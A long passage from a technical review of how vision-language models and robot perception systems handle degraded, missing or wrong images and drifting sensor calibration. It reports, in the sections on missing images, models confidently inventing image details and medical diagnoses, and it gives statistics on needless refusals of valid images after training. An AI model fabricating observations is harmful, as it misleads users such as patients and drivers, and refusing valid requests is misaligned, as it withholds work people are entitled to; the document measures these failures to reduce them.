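The models refused to answer more often as images got worse, but this depended on the type of damage. They were more likely to recognise heavy blur than noise, and sometimes took a noisy photograph for a pointillist painting. GPT-4 Vision refused the most blurred images and was also the best calibrated on them. When the researchers asked for a range that would contain the number of objects with 95% certainty, the models almost never refused, and in most conditions their range contained the true number less than a quarter of the time.

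Refusals also affect how the scores should be read, because Borszukovszki and colleagues excluded refused questions from both accuracy and ECE. Suppose a model declines 40 of 100 images and answers the other 60 at 90% confidence, getting 48 right. Its ECE is 0.10. If it had also guessed on the 40 it declined, at the same confidence and with 10 right, its ECE would have been 0.32. Refusing those images is a real improvement, but a model could also get a low ECE by refusing nearly everything, so the refusal rate should be reported with the ECE.

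The question sets were small (36 easy questions, 29 hard ones and 13 counting tasks), and newer models have since replaced the three that were tested. The results are stronger evidence for measuring refusals separately than for any conclusion about how current models behave.

### What temperature scaling can and cannot repair

Temperature scaling, the standard correction for overconfidence, divides all the class scores by a constant, called the temperature, before the softmax step. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Engineers choose the temperature that best fits a set of labeled images, which are normally clean.

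That choice made Qwen2-VL's worst case, severe low light, even worse. On clean images, the model stated about 90% confidence and was right 99% of the time, so Ferdous's fitting procedure set the temperature to 0.5, which raises confidence. With two outcomes, right or wrong, halving the temperature squares the odds. Confidence of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 98.8% (81 to 1), which almost exactly matches the accuracy on clean images. But the same rule raises the 87% confidence stated in severe low light to about 98%, when only 22% of the answers were right. ECE also rose in four other conditions, all with accuracy of 93% or lower.

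The effect under degradation seems to depend largely on whether the model starts out overconfident or underconfident. The last row of the table comes from *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Confidence on clean images | ECE without scaling | ECE with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, severe low light | Too low | 0.650 | 0.756 |
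| Satellite-trained encoders, cloud level 3 | About right | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Vision transformer, small photographs, level 5 | Too high | 0.330 | 0.293 |

Hekler and colleagues found the same harm in EVA, one of the newer underconfident classifiers. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.034 at level 5. Most of the error remained even in the favourable case in the last row.

Chakraborty and colleagues set a separate temperature for each image. They rank each answer's confidence against those in the clean calibration set and give low-ranking answers a higher temperature, which reduces their confidence further. This cut the ECE in the last row to 0.099 without using any degraded images. The method relies on doubtful answers already having lower confidence, so it would probably do little for Qwen2-VL in the dark. More generally, Su and colleagues point out that recalibration changes confidence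 values but not their order, so it cannot improve a poor AUROC.

### Planning a test

These studies disagree partly because they measure different kinds of confidence, in models that differ in their initial accuracy and in how much of it they lose. A tester therefore cannot assume that another model's result applies, and has to report each type and level of degradation separately. An average can hide a condition in which the confidence measure fails. For example, Qwen2-VL's token probability has a high average AUROC of 0.92 across all the conditions with a score. But if one image in ten were severely dark and the rest were clean, the model would make about 78 mistakes on the dark images and 9 on the clean ones in a set of 1,000. Nearly 90% of its mistakes would be on images where token probability barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

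Tests on clean images are also a poor basis for choosing between models. When Lehmann and colleagues ranked their encoders by ECE, the order on clean images was almost unrelated to the order under cloud. One encoder was the best calibrated under moderate cloud but only average under motion blur.

The number of mistakes matters more than the number of images, because AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones. Collecting 50 mistakes takes about 5,000 images at 99% accuracy, but only about 64 at 22%. A team that can't collect thousands of clean images should concentrate on degradation levels at which accuracy has started to fall, and treat an AUROC based on one or two mistakes as unknown.

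If confidence stays high in a condition where accuracy collapses, no confidence threshold will make the model safe there. Ferdous recommends checking image quality first, and a simple brightness check would probably catch the dark food photographs. But it would pass a clear photograph of an unfamiliar object, so the test set should include such photographs too. Su and colleagues found the least overconfidence in categories with many subtypes in training, such as dogs, which had 117. For a vehicle detector trained mostly on cars and vans, the test set should include clear pictures of tractors and mobility scooters as well as pictures of cars in fog.

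## Testing whether a model notices a missing or wrong image

A vision-language model may receive a question without an image because the upload failed, or with a sharp, well-lit image of something else because software attached the wrong file. Tests that gradually blur or darken images cover neither case, and a brightness check would pass the wrong file. Testers therefore need a separate test of whether the model notices that an image is missing or wrong.

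### One question, four conditions

The tester asks the same question under four conditions and counts the replies that describe things the image did not show.

| Condition | Good reply | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Right image | The answer | A needless refusal |
| No image | A statement that no image arrived | A description of an image |
| Blank image | A statement that the image is blank | A description of something in it |
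| Genuine but wrong image | A statement that it does not show what the question is about | An answer as if it did |

The test should include the right image because a model that refused every question would score perfectly on the other three conditions. The wrong images should include some of the same kind as the right one, such as another patient's chest X-ray, and some of a different kind, such as a street scene.

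Accuracy can't replace this count. A model that answers "no fracture" without an X-ray will often be right, because many X-rays show no fracture.

A second language model usually counts the failures, and its instructions affect the result. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge that read only the reply with one that also received a caption of the image shown. The judge with the caption found 190 replies that pointed out a problem with a wrong image of the right kind. The reply-only judge counted 134 of these as failures because its instructions covered only missing images. The judge with the caption also overcounted failures. It caught 96% of the failures that human reviewers identified, but only 60% of the replies it flagged were real failures. Published failure rates of this kind are therefore probably too high.

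### Descriptions of images that never existed

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "mirage" for a reply that describes visual details, without any sign of doubt, when the model has received no image. The Stanford team wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to number plates, and sent them without images to leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models produced mirages in over 60% of cases on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages in 90% to 100% of cases.

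The models made up specific answers. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas number plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 said kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 said heart muscle, each with supporting details.

The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, again without sending any. It named a disease more often than it answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, although those two were among the most common single outcomes. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. This result comes from one model, and the prompt falsely stated that the message had one attachment. Mirages can also be falsely reassuring, as when GPT-5 reported a normal chest X-ray that did not exist.

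### High scores without images

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard sets of image questions, with and without the images, and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Part of that is luck, because guessing on yes/no questions is right half the time. A model with 70% accuracy when it has the images would get a mirage score of 71% by guessing without them. The prompts for several question sets also required the model to choose an option. The scores therefore measure how easy the questions are to guess, and are little evidence of whether a model would decline to answer if it could.

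The study's counts for three of the sets also show large differences between models.

| Question set | Random guessing | GPT-5.1 without / with images | Gemini 3 Pro without / with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 44% / 62% | 32% / 69% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 44% / 66% | 38% / 78% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | 48% / 76% | 45% / 81% |

Without the images, GPT-5.1 kept 63% to 71% of its accuracy on these sets, and Gemini 3 Pro kept 47% to 55%. Of the three models with published counts, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy with images and the lowest without them, so its lead came from using the images.

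Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the benchmark's creators wrote their questions. A high score on that benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model can read X-rays.

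To address this, the team drops every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image, which removed about three-quarters of the questions in the three sets above. This also discards questions that a model guessed correctly by luck. If three models chose at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, so luck could account for much of the 77% removed from MicroVQA. Open-ended questions are harder to guess. When Ahmed and colleagues removed the images from 1,935 of them, at least one of five models answered correctly in 17.5% of cases.

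In another comparison, the Stanford team told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three sets. The researchers infer that a model responding as if it had an image uses hidden patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. That is plausible but unproven, because the guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, which may also have affected accuracy. Either way, asking a model to guess is an unreliable way to find the questions it can answer without the image.

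### DriveBench: driving questions about black images

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test for driving. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 20,498 questions about 19,200 camera frames. They tested 12 models in 17 settings: clean images, 15 kinds of corruption, and a "text-only" setting in which the models received black images.

One type of question was about how another road user was moving and had three answer options. GPT-4o, a leading model when the study began, was right 59.0% of the time with clean images and 59.5% with black ones. On open-ended questions about what would happen next and what the car should do, it scored about 95% as high with black images as with clean ones. People got 93.3% of the movement questions right with clean images and did much worse with corrupted ones, so the corruption removed useful information.

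Some models depended more on the image. The larger version of Qwen2-VL fell from 60.0% to 23.5% accuracy on the movement questions, below the 33% expected from guessing. A tester can't tell from accuracy alone whether the model declined to answer or chose wrong options, so they have to read the replies.

The problem was hard to see in ordinary scores partly because the data were unbalanced. In the driving dataset that DriveBench draws on, going straight was the correct answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's next move, so a model could score above 70% by always giving that answer. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the options, but the questions still named the camera and the object's position in the frame, and a model could often make a good guess from those details alone.

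The scoring methods also hid the problem. Some count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, which rewards the right phrasing even when the answer names the wrong object. Others use a language model as the grader, and a grader with no information about the scene can give high marks to generic advice such as keeping a safe distance. Grades separated good answers from bad ones better when the grader also received the question and details of the scene.

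The researchers also tried mentioning the damage in the question. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 percentage points when the question referred to a crashed camera, and some models began to reply that they could not tell. Xie and colleagues conclude that models have some awareness of damage but rarely mention it unprompted. Their evidence is mixed, because the question had already revealed the damage. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to name the type of damage, it was right in 57% of weather cases but only 29% of cases with water or dirt on the lens.

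### Does the question invite the error?

Because a question about "this X-ray" implies that there is one, a critic could say that the model is only accepting the user's premise and that the test penalises it for cooperating.

Wording strongly affects whether a model notices that an image is missing. Asadi and colleagues found that models noticed missing images more often in the companies' chat apps than when software called them directly. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt removed the apps' advantage.

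OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the clearest measurement. OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and counted how often its models tried to answer anyway.

| Model | Strict output rules | Lenient output rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 54% |

A strict output rule, such as answering only with an integer, leaves the model no permitted way to report a missing chart. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 prioritized following the instruction over declining to answer. But strict rules explain only part of the problem, since GPT-5.2 still attempted an answer more than half the time under lenient rules, and GPT-5.1 did about equally well under both.

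A model can also avoid the error when the question implies an image. In an earlier test with the CharXiv images removed, OpenAI found that o3 gave confident answers 86.7% of the time and GPT-5 only 9%. The rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 shows that a later model can lose the ability to notice a missing image, so a company should repeat the test whenever it changes models.

The objection is fair for a conversation, where a person would notice an answer about a picture they never sent, but weaker for automated systems. Inspection software sends the same prompt whether or not the photograph arrived, often requires a fixed format, and passes the reply to another program. If that prompt makes the error more likely, it does so every time an upload fails. Testers should therefore use the deployed system's exact prompt. Designers can include "no usable image" among the permitted answers and use ordinary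 code to check that a file exists before calling the model.

None of these tests covers a model released since mid-2026. The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers harmful requests that combine text and images, not missing or wrong images. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are among the newest models with published results. Ahmed and colleagues tested these and two other models with the images removed. When asked about scanned documents, the five models declined to answer 43% of the time and gave an answer 39% of the time. When asked about microscopy images, they gave an answer 86% of the time and almost never declined. The remaining replies were empty and came mostly from GPT-5.5, so the test provides little evidence about that model.

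### Why standard training doesn't penalise mirages

Ahmed and colleagues trace the behaviour to the usual −ln(p) training penalty on the confidence p in the correct answer. A model that ignores the image pays an extra average penalty of

H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V)

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer A given only the question Q. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the image V is also known. If the question alone nearly determines the answer, the difference is small.

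Suppose that 90% of the training questions asking whether a lung is clear have the answer "yes". A model that ignores the X-rays does best by giving "yes" a confidence of 90%, and its average penalty is

−0.9 × ln(0.9) − 0.1 × ln(0.1) = 0.33

A model that reads every X-ray perfectly would have a penalty of zero. If 99% of the answers are "yes", a model that ignores the X-rays would have a penalty of just 0.06, so training only slightly favors a model that uses them.

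The penalty also applies only to training images, and standard training sets have no examples where the image is missing or mismatched. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that, given such an example, a model answers as if it had received the kind of image that usually accompanies the question. People tend to collect images that show something notable, which would explain why the medical findings that models invent tend to indicate disease. The researchers assume this mechanism and do not test it directly.

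### Teaching a model to decline

Their training method, TIDE, adds the missing cases. Its first stage trains the link between the image and language parts of the model to match each question with its correct image among five candidates. The second stage uses each of 3,000 questions four times, once with the right image and three times with a counterfactual one, which is blank, wrong but of the right kind, or of a different kind. The target is the normal answer when the image is right, and otherwise a sentence declining to answer and giving the reason.

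The researchers trained ten models with TIDE, repeating the training on three of them from different random starting points, for 15 runs in total. They measured how often bad images produced a mirage, which here includes answering about a blank or wrong image as if it were the right one. On 1,000 new questions, this rate fell in every run. It ranged from 45.0% to 88.2% before training and from 2.9% to 18.1% after. On MMStar, a separate benchmark, the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% and accuracy hardly changed.

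The table shows the average of four runs on one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mirage on a blank image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirage on a wrong image of a different kind | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirage on a wrong image of the right kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Needless refusal of the right image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Most of the remaining errors involve a wrong image of the expected kind, and training may be unable to fix some of these. If hospital software attaches another patient's chest X-ray to a question about a broken rib, nothing in the picture reveals the mistake. Comparing the patient number on the file with the one on the request would catch it.

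The main drawback is needless refusals, which ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In one run on InternVL3-8B, mirages fell to 2.9%, but the model refused to answer for 44.3% of the right images and its accuracy dropped from 52.9% to 35.9%. Engineers can adjust the balance between refusals and mirages afterwards by making the first word of a refusal less likely. In one run, this cut needless refusals from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised mirages from 6.0% to 10.3%.

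Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many images are bad. Suppose a system handles 10,000 questions and 10 of the images are bad, split evenly among the three kinds in the table. Training would prevent about 3.6 mirages and add about 1,220 needless refusals, or roughly 340 for each mirage prevented. If 500 of the images were bad, it would add between six and seven needless refusals for each mirage prevented.

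Experiments that left out parts of the training data are the most useful for anyone adapting a model. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on correct images raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%, so a company that adapts a model to its own clean photographs may make this problem much worse. Adding blank images to the training data eliminated mirages on blank images but left the rate at 91.6% on wrong ones. Adding unanswerable questions about correct images, rather than adding bad images, also did little, leaving the rate at 77.3%. Random wrong images worked about as well as carefully selected ones.

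The experiments also show that the second stage produces most of the improvement. The first stage alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%, and running both stages gave about the same result as running the second alone. Ahmed and colleagues prove that one version of the image-matching penalty rules out models that ignore the image, but they trained with a different version.

### Checking from outside the model

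A company that can't retrain its model can check inputs before they reach it. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, did this with a separate network that measures how well an image matches a question. Across 14 models and 19,004 test cases, the check cut the share of cases that produced a mirage from between 57.3% and 75.0% to 7.5%. But it was only 83.5% accurate at sorting inputs into three groups: related, unrelated, and blank or noisy.

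Ahmed and colleagues, whose team shares members with that one, compared such checks with training and with simple instructions. The table uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B and one of the more cautious training runs.

| Safeguard | Mirages on bad images | Needless refusals of right images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Training to decline | 6.0% | 29.2% |
| Separate network that matches image and question | 6.0% | 25.8% |
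| Instruction to abstain when unsure of the evidence | 7.0% | 38.0% |
| Model first judges whether the image fits | 0.8% | 71.4% |

The separate network prevented as many mirages as training did, but the trained model correctly answered 45% of the questions that had the right image, compared with 38% for the original model used with the network. On most of the other models, training also left fewer mirages than the network did at the same refusal rate.

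### What probes of internal activity can detect

A model can also ignore an image that is present and correct, and its reply may look the same as one based on the image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a network's behaviour from the numbers the network computes internally.

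Nobody can observe directly whether a reply used the image, so the researchers ran each question with and without its image and compared the replies. If both replies gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the reply mirage-like. If the reply without the image stated that an image was needed, they labelled the reply with the image genuine. To stop the probes from relying on the topic, they paired slightly reworded versions of the same question that had received different labels.

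Simple probes on the models' main internal signal were right 57% to 75% of the time on these paired data, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used only the text of the replies was right 45% to 67% of the time. Probes that used the difference in internal activity between the runs with and without the image were right 71% to 97% of the time, but these figures are less impressive than they look because the labels also came from comparing the two runs.

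The probes worked best on radiology questions, which give few clues in their text. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model forms something like a false image internally, and in the other it answers from the wording alone. They present this as a hypothesis, since they did not alter the model's internal activity to see whether its replies changed. If they are right, removing guessable questions from training data would help only with the second kind.

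Probes are not yet competitive as a safeguard. When Ahmed and colleagues used the published code to block mirages, 13.1% still got through, and accuracy on right images was 39.4%. For a model trained with TIDE's second stage alone, the figures were 6.4% and 50.6%. The more accurate probes also require running the model a second time, without the image, for every question. Comparing the two replies directly has a further weakness, because a model may answer "the road is clear" whether it uses a photograph of an empty road or ignores it.

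## Detecting sensors that have moved out of calibration

A camera that has shifted on its mount still produces normal-looking images. They are sharp, well lit and up to date, so they pass checks for blur, darkness and frozen frames. The error is in the stored calibration, which no longer matches the camera's position or angle.

### Three kinds of sensor calibration

A camera's internal calibration includes its focal length, which determines how many pixels one degree of the scene covers, and the point on the image sensor that lies behind the centre of the lens. External calibration is a sensor's position and angle relative to the vehicle or to another sensor. A robot arm guided by a camera also needs camera-to-arm calibration, which converts a position in the camera's view into a movement of the arm.

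External, internal, and camera-to-arm calibration can all drift. *Auditing Targetless Camera–LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (Ma and Yan, 2026) attributes drift in external calibration to vibration, repeated heating and cooling, and mounting tolerances. Heat can also move a lens slightly relative to its image sensor, which changes the internal calibration. Camera-to-arm calibration becomes wrong when someone bumps the camera or bolts the arm to a different table.

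If a sensor turns and its stored angle stays the same, objects appear to one side of their true positions by

error = distance × tan(angle)

| Angle error | Object 10 m away | 50 m away | 100 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 0.09 m | 0.44 m | 0.87 m |
| 1° | 0.17 m | 0.87 m | 1.75 m |
| 2° | 0.35 m | 1.75 m | 3.49 m |

Motorway lanes are typically about 3.5 metres wide, so at 100 metres a calibration error of 1° shifts a car's apparent position by half a lane, and 2° shifts it by a whole lane. Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp (2026) point out in *FlowCalib* that a car ahead can then appear to be in the next lane, or a car in the next lane can appear to be straight ahead, which causes needless braking.

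Other calibration errors follow different patterns. A sensor that slides 5 cm without turning misplaces everything by 5 cm, near or far. If a camera's true focal length is 2% longer than the stored one, an object 10 metres to the side appears 20 cm too far out, while an object straight ahead appears in the right direction.

### LIBERO-RIG: eleven hardware changes

In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how such faults affect vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce robot movements. They used LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and altered only the hardware, in 11 ways at five severity levels each. Nine models attempted 881,500 episodes in total, without any information about the fault.

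Eight of the models ran every group of tasks. Their average success rate fell from 93.2% with normal hardware to 91.4%, 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9% at the five levels. The table shows the middle level.

| Hardware change | Does it alter the images? | Size at the middle level | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main camera moved but still aimed at the workspace | Yes | 20° around the workspace, and nearer or farther | 44.8% |
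| Main camera turned | Yes | 10° | 59.6% |
| Arm's base moved | Yes | 5 cm and 10° | 69.2% |
| Camera-to-arm angle wrong | No | 10° | 75.2% |
| Different lens | Yes | View 8° wider or narrower | 77.7% |
| Different control rate | No | 50 commands per second instead of 20 | 78.6% |
| Table raised or lowered | Yes | 4 cm | 84.6% |
| Gripper pads worn or oversized | Only in close-ups | 15% | 84.6% |
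| Wrist camera shifted | Yes | 4° and 1 cm | 89.0% |
| Movements too strong or too weak | No | 20% | 90.8% |
| Noise in the reported arm position | No | 1 cm and 2° | 93.1% |

The researchers chose the sizes separately for each change, so the order of the rows depends partly on those choices. They don't claim that the levels match drift measured on real robots. The small loss at the first level, where the camera turned by 2°, is weak evidence about cars, because a robot arm works at close range, where 2° causes only a small error (3.5 cm at one metre).

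The tasks were still possible under most of these faults. When the researchers replayed human demonstrations and compensated for the wrong camera-to-arm angle, the arm succeeded about as often as without the fault, even at 25°. Moving the camera sometimes put an object out of view, but that doesn't explain the worst results. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 95% to 23% on one group of tasks at the fourth level of camera movement, although every object it needed was still visible.

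A wrong control rate can make a robot fail without altering any of its camera images. At 5 commands per second instead of 20, the average success rate was 15.3%. Each command then acts for four times as long, so the arm overshoots. When the researchers replayed one sequence at both rates, the hand travelled 17.4 cm at the slower rate and 4.8 cm at the faster one.

### What training on altered images did not fix

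One of the nine models, OFT-Plus, is OpenVLA-OFT with further training on altered scenes, including moved cameras. Averaged over the five levels, it succeeded 86.7% of the time with a turned camera, compared with 70.1% for the original. With a wrong camera-to-arm angle, OFT-Plus succeeded 66.3% of the time and the original 67.3%. The extra training also didn't help with the wrist camera, which had stayed in its normal position during that training. A test that moved only the main camera would therefore have made OFT-Plus look robust in general.

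The wrong camera-to-arm angle barely affected a model called X-VLA, which succeeded 96.8% of the time, compared with 97.6% on normal hardware. The other models that ran every task succeeded between 46.0% and 78.1% of the time with the wrong angle. X-VLA outputs absolute positions for the hand to reach, whereas the others output relative movements such as "5 cm forward".

The difference matters because a controller can keep correcting towards an absolute position. Suppose the hand is 30 cm from its goal and every movement goes 10° off course. The first movement ends 5.2 cm from the goal. If the controller measures the remaining gap before each new movement, the second ends 0.9 cm away and the third 0.2 cm away. A model that plans several relative movements from one image can't make these corrections until the next image arrives.

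Cui and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis, because X-VLA also differs from the other models in its training data and in how many movements it plans at once. The simulated fault turned the arm's movements but left the goal in the right place. Repeated correction would not protect against a calibration error that shifts the goal itself, because it would bring the hand to the wrong spot. Consistent with this, X-VLA's average success was only 29.5% when the main camera was moved.

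### Why noise in the reported arm position did no harm

A robot arm's joint sensors feed two pieces of software. The controller uses the readings to carry out each movement, and the learned model uses a copy of them to locate the hand. LIBERO-RIG added noise only to the copy, so the controller still moved the arm correctly.

Three of the nine models never read that copy. Five others read it but lost at most four percentage points at the highest noise level (5 cm and 8°), apparently because they located the hand in the images. X-VLA, which relies on the reported position to set its goals, lost 19.9 points.

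OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96% of episodes on one group of tasks when only the copy of the readings was noisy, but in 47% when the researchers put 2 cm of noise into the controller's own readings. A failing joint sensor would normally corrupt both, so the 96% success rate doesn't show that robots tolerate bad joint sensors.

Models that calculate with the stored camera settings are also vulnerable to errors in those settings. *PEAfowl*, by Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a model for two-armed robots that uses the settings to combine four camera views in one three-dimensional space. The researchers gave the model wrong settings but left the colour images unchanged. Its success rate fell from 72.4% to 66.4% with typical errors of 1° and 5 mm, to 49.2% at 3° and 15 mm, and to 32.4% at 5° and 30 mm. Each test also included small lens errors, which may account for part of the drop. Noise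 of 2 cm in the measured distances made no difference.

Using the settings can still be worthwhile. In scenes with random clutter and lighting, the model succeeded 25.0% of the time with the largest calibration errors, while a comparison model with correct settings succeeded 11.8% of the time.

### Classifying a camera and lidar as aligned or not

Because a single image doesn't reveal the fault, a detector needs something to compare it with. Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues (2025), in *Cal or No Cal?*, compared a car's camera with its lidar:

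1. Software uses the stored calibration to project the lidar's points onto the camera image. This produces a second picture that gives the distance at scattered pixels. If the calibration is right, the jump in distance at the edge of a parked car falls on the car's outline in the photograph.
2. Two small networks convert the photograph and the distance picture into grids of numbers.
3. Training brings the numbers at matching grid positions closer together for aligned pairs and pushes them apart for misaligned ones.
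4. Another network takes both grids and classifies the pair as aligned or misaligned.

The researchers created misaligned pairs by changing the stored calibration of recorded drives. The classifier was 99.0% accurate for angle errors of 0.5° to 1°, the smallest they tested, and missed 2% of the misaligned pairs. It was 99.2% accurate for shifts of 4 to 10 cm. They reported no false alarms in either test. One check took 27 milliseconds on a data-centre processor.

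The test behind these figures was easier than real use because it left out borderline errors. The "aligned" pairs had errors of at most 0.1° and 5 mm, and the test included nothing between those values and the smallest misalignments. The detector could classify a car with an error of 0.3° as either aligned or misaligned. The test drive also had only 4,541 frames. Even if none of them had produced a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,500, which is 24 per hour for a car that checks ten frames a second. Engineers can screen out brief false alarms by requiring the alarm to persist before the car acts on it, since a bent mount stays bent.

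The classifier was less accurate on lens errors, which it was not trained to detect. It caught 93% of errors of 10% to 20% in the lens settings and 88% of smaller ones. Tahiraj and colleagues note that software cannot easily distinguish lens errors from a turned sensor, so an automatic correction may change the stored angle when the lens is at fault.

### Finding which sensor moved

A mismatch between camera and lidar doesn't show which of them moved. Turning the lidar 3° one way produces the same mismatch as turning the camera 3° the other way. But when Tahiraj and colleagues tested both errors on four object detectors that combine the two sensors, accuracy dropped sharply only when the lidar was turned. They also point out that automatic correction methods usually adjust the lidar to fit the camera. If the camera is the one that moved, this miscalibrates a lidar that was correct.

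The FlowCalib system checks a car's lidar against the car's own motion. As the car drives straight ahead, a lamp post should appear to move straight back towards it. If the lidar has turned by 1°, the post appears 0.87 metres to one side of its true position when it is 50 metres ahead, and 0.70 metres when it is 40 metres ahead. The post therefore seems to slide sideways by about 17 cm over those 10 metres, and so does every other stationary object.

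The software first removes the road surface, where points are hard to match between scans, and then all moving objects. Next it estimates how each remaining point moved from one scan to the next. A network uses these movements, and summaries of their lengths and directions, to estimate whether the lidar has turned and around which axis. In the tests, the researchers removed moving objects using human-made labels, which a car on the road would not have.

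| State of the lidar | Share that FlowCalib flagged |
|---|---|
| Aligned to within 0.4° | 26% |
| Turned by 0.5° to 1° | 80% |
| Turned by 1° to 2° | 80% |
| Turned by 2° to 5° | 90% |
| Turned left or right only | 96% |
| Rolled to one side only | 93% |
| Tilted up or down only | 25% |

The check was right 81% of the time overall. However, it was no more likely to raise an alarm for a lidar tilted only up or down than for an aligned one, so it doesn't protect against that fault. Tahiraj and colleagues suggest that this is because a tilt makes all points drift up or down uniformly, which leaves a less distinctive pattern. Other methods use the road surface as a reference for tilt.

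With false alarms on a quarter of aligned samples, FlowCalib is unsuitable as the only detector. It is more useful after a camera–lidar check has already found a mismatch. Suppose that one sensor has turned left or right and that each is equally likely to be at fault. If FlowCalib flags the lidar, the chance that the lidar moved is

0.96 / (0.96 + 0.26) = 79%

If it doesn't, the chance that the camera moved is 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.04), or about 95%.

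A robot arm can use its own movements as evidence in the same way. In *Reflective VLA*, Lian, Yu and Zhang (2026) gave a model a record of up to seven earlier steps, each with an image, the commanded movement and an image of the result. When actual movements differed from commanded ones by a constant offset, the record raised the success rate from 55.2% to 61.3%. Earlier images alone didn't help (55.0%), and images with commands helped only a little (57.4%), so most of the gain came from comparing commands with results.

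The method also worked on a real arm with the camera in positions not covered in training. Success at putting an object into a box rose from 32% to 76%, and into a small bowl from 16% to 64%, with 25 trials for each figure. But the model outputs only movements, so it can compensate for a loose camera mount without anyone learning that the mount is loose.

### An audit of automatic correction

Once a detector has found a misalignment, software can try to correct it. Ma and Yan audited a common correction method, which searches for the small rotation and shift that best align jumps in lidar distance with edges in the camera image. They added known errors to the calibration of 27 recorded drives. Mild drift was a rotation of 0.5° to 2° and a shift of 2 to 10 cm, and severe drift was a rotation of 5° to 10° and a shift of 20 to 35 cm.

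| Drift | Frames used | Effect on the angle error | Effect on the position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 | 5.0° worse | 25 cm worse |
| Severe | 1 | No clear change | 13 cm worse |
| Mild | 20 | 2.6° worse | 33 cm worse |
| Severe | 20 | 2.5° better | 18 cm worse |

With a single frame, mild drift grew from an average of 1.25° to 6.24°. For an object 50 metres away, that can raise the error from 1.1 to 5.5 metres.

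The search failed because leaves, shadows and road markings also produce edges in an image, and lidar points can line up with those by accident. After the single-frame correction of mild drift, 53% of the lidar points lay within three pixels of an image edge, compared with 46% under the true calibration, so the software scored the wrong calibration higher. On a second set of recordings, the search moved 8° to 10° away from a correct calibration in more than 90% of scenes.

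Ma and Yan also count the 20-frame correction of severe drift as a failure, because their combined score treats one metre of position error as equal to 57° of angle error. That weighting suits objects about a metre away. At 50 metres, removing 2.5° of angle error can bring an object more than two metres closer to its true position, which far outweighs an extra 18 cm of position error. The correction might therefore help a car with badly misaligned sensors locate distant traffic. But the same software makes mild drift worse, so the car would need a reliable way to distinguish mild drift from severe drift.

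The software's confidence did not reliably identify bad corrections. For single-frame corrections, its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.51 under mild drift, about the same as chance, and 0.65 under severe drift. Pooling the two raised the AUROC to 0.75, but only because confidence was higher under severe drift, where corrections helped more often. Agreement between searches from different starting points was a better signal, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.76 for 20-frame corrections.

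Even so, no threshold on that signal passed the audit's safety rule, and the system accepted none of 2,748 proposed corrections. This was partly because the rule also failed any threshold that rightly rejected every correction on drives without drift. A separate analysis of 60 drives, which allowed up to 5% false acceptances, found no usable threshold either.

### How a wrong correction builds up

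The audit also measured the error in the car's tracked position when software applies every correction. Over 15 drives, the average position error was 4.5 metres with the true calibration, 7.5 metres with the uncorrected drift and 20.5 metres with constant correction. Position tracking adds each estimated movement to the previous ones, so a wrong calibration adds a new error at every step. The average mismatch between projected lidar points and tracked image features was slightly smaller with constant correction than with the true calibration. An engineer who monitored only that mismatch would have concluded that the correction was working.

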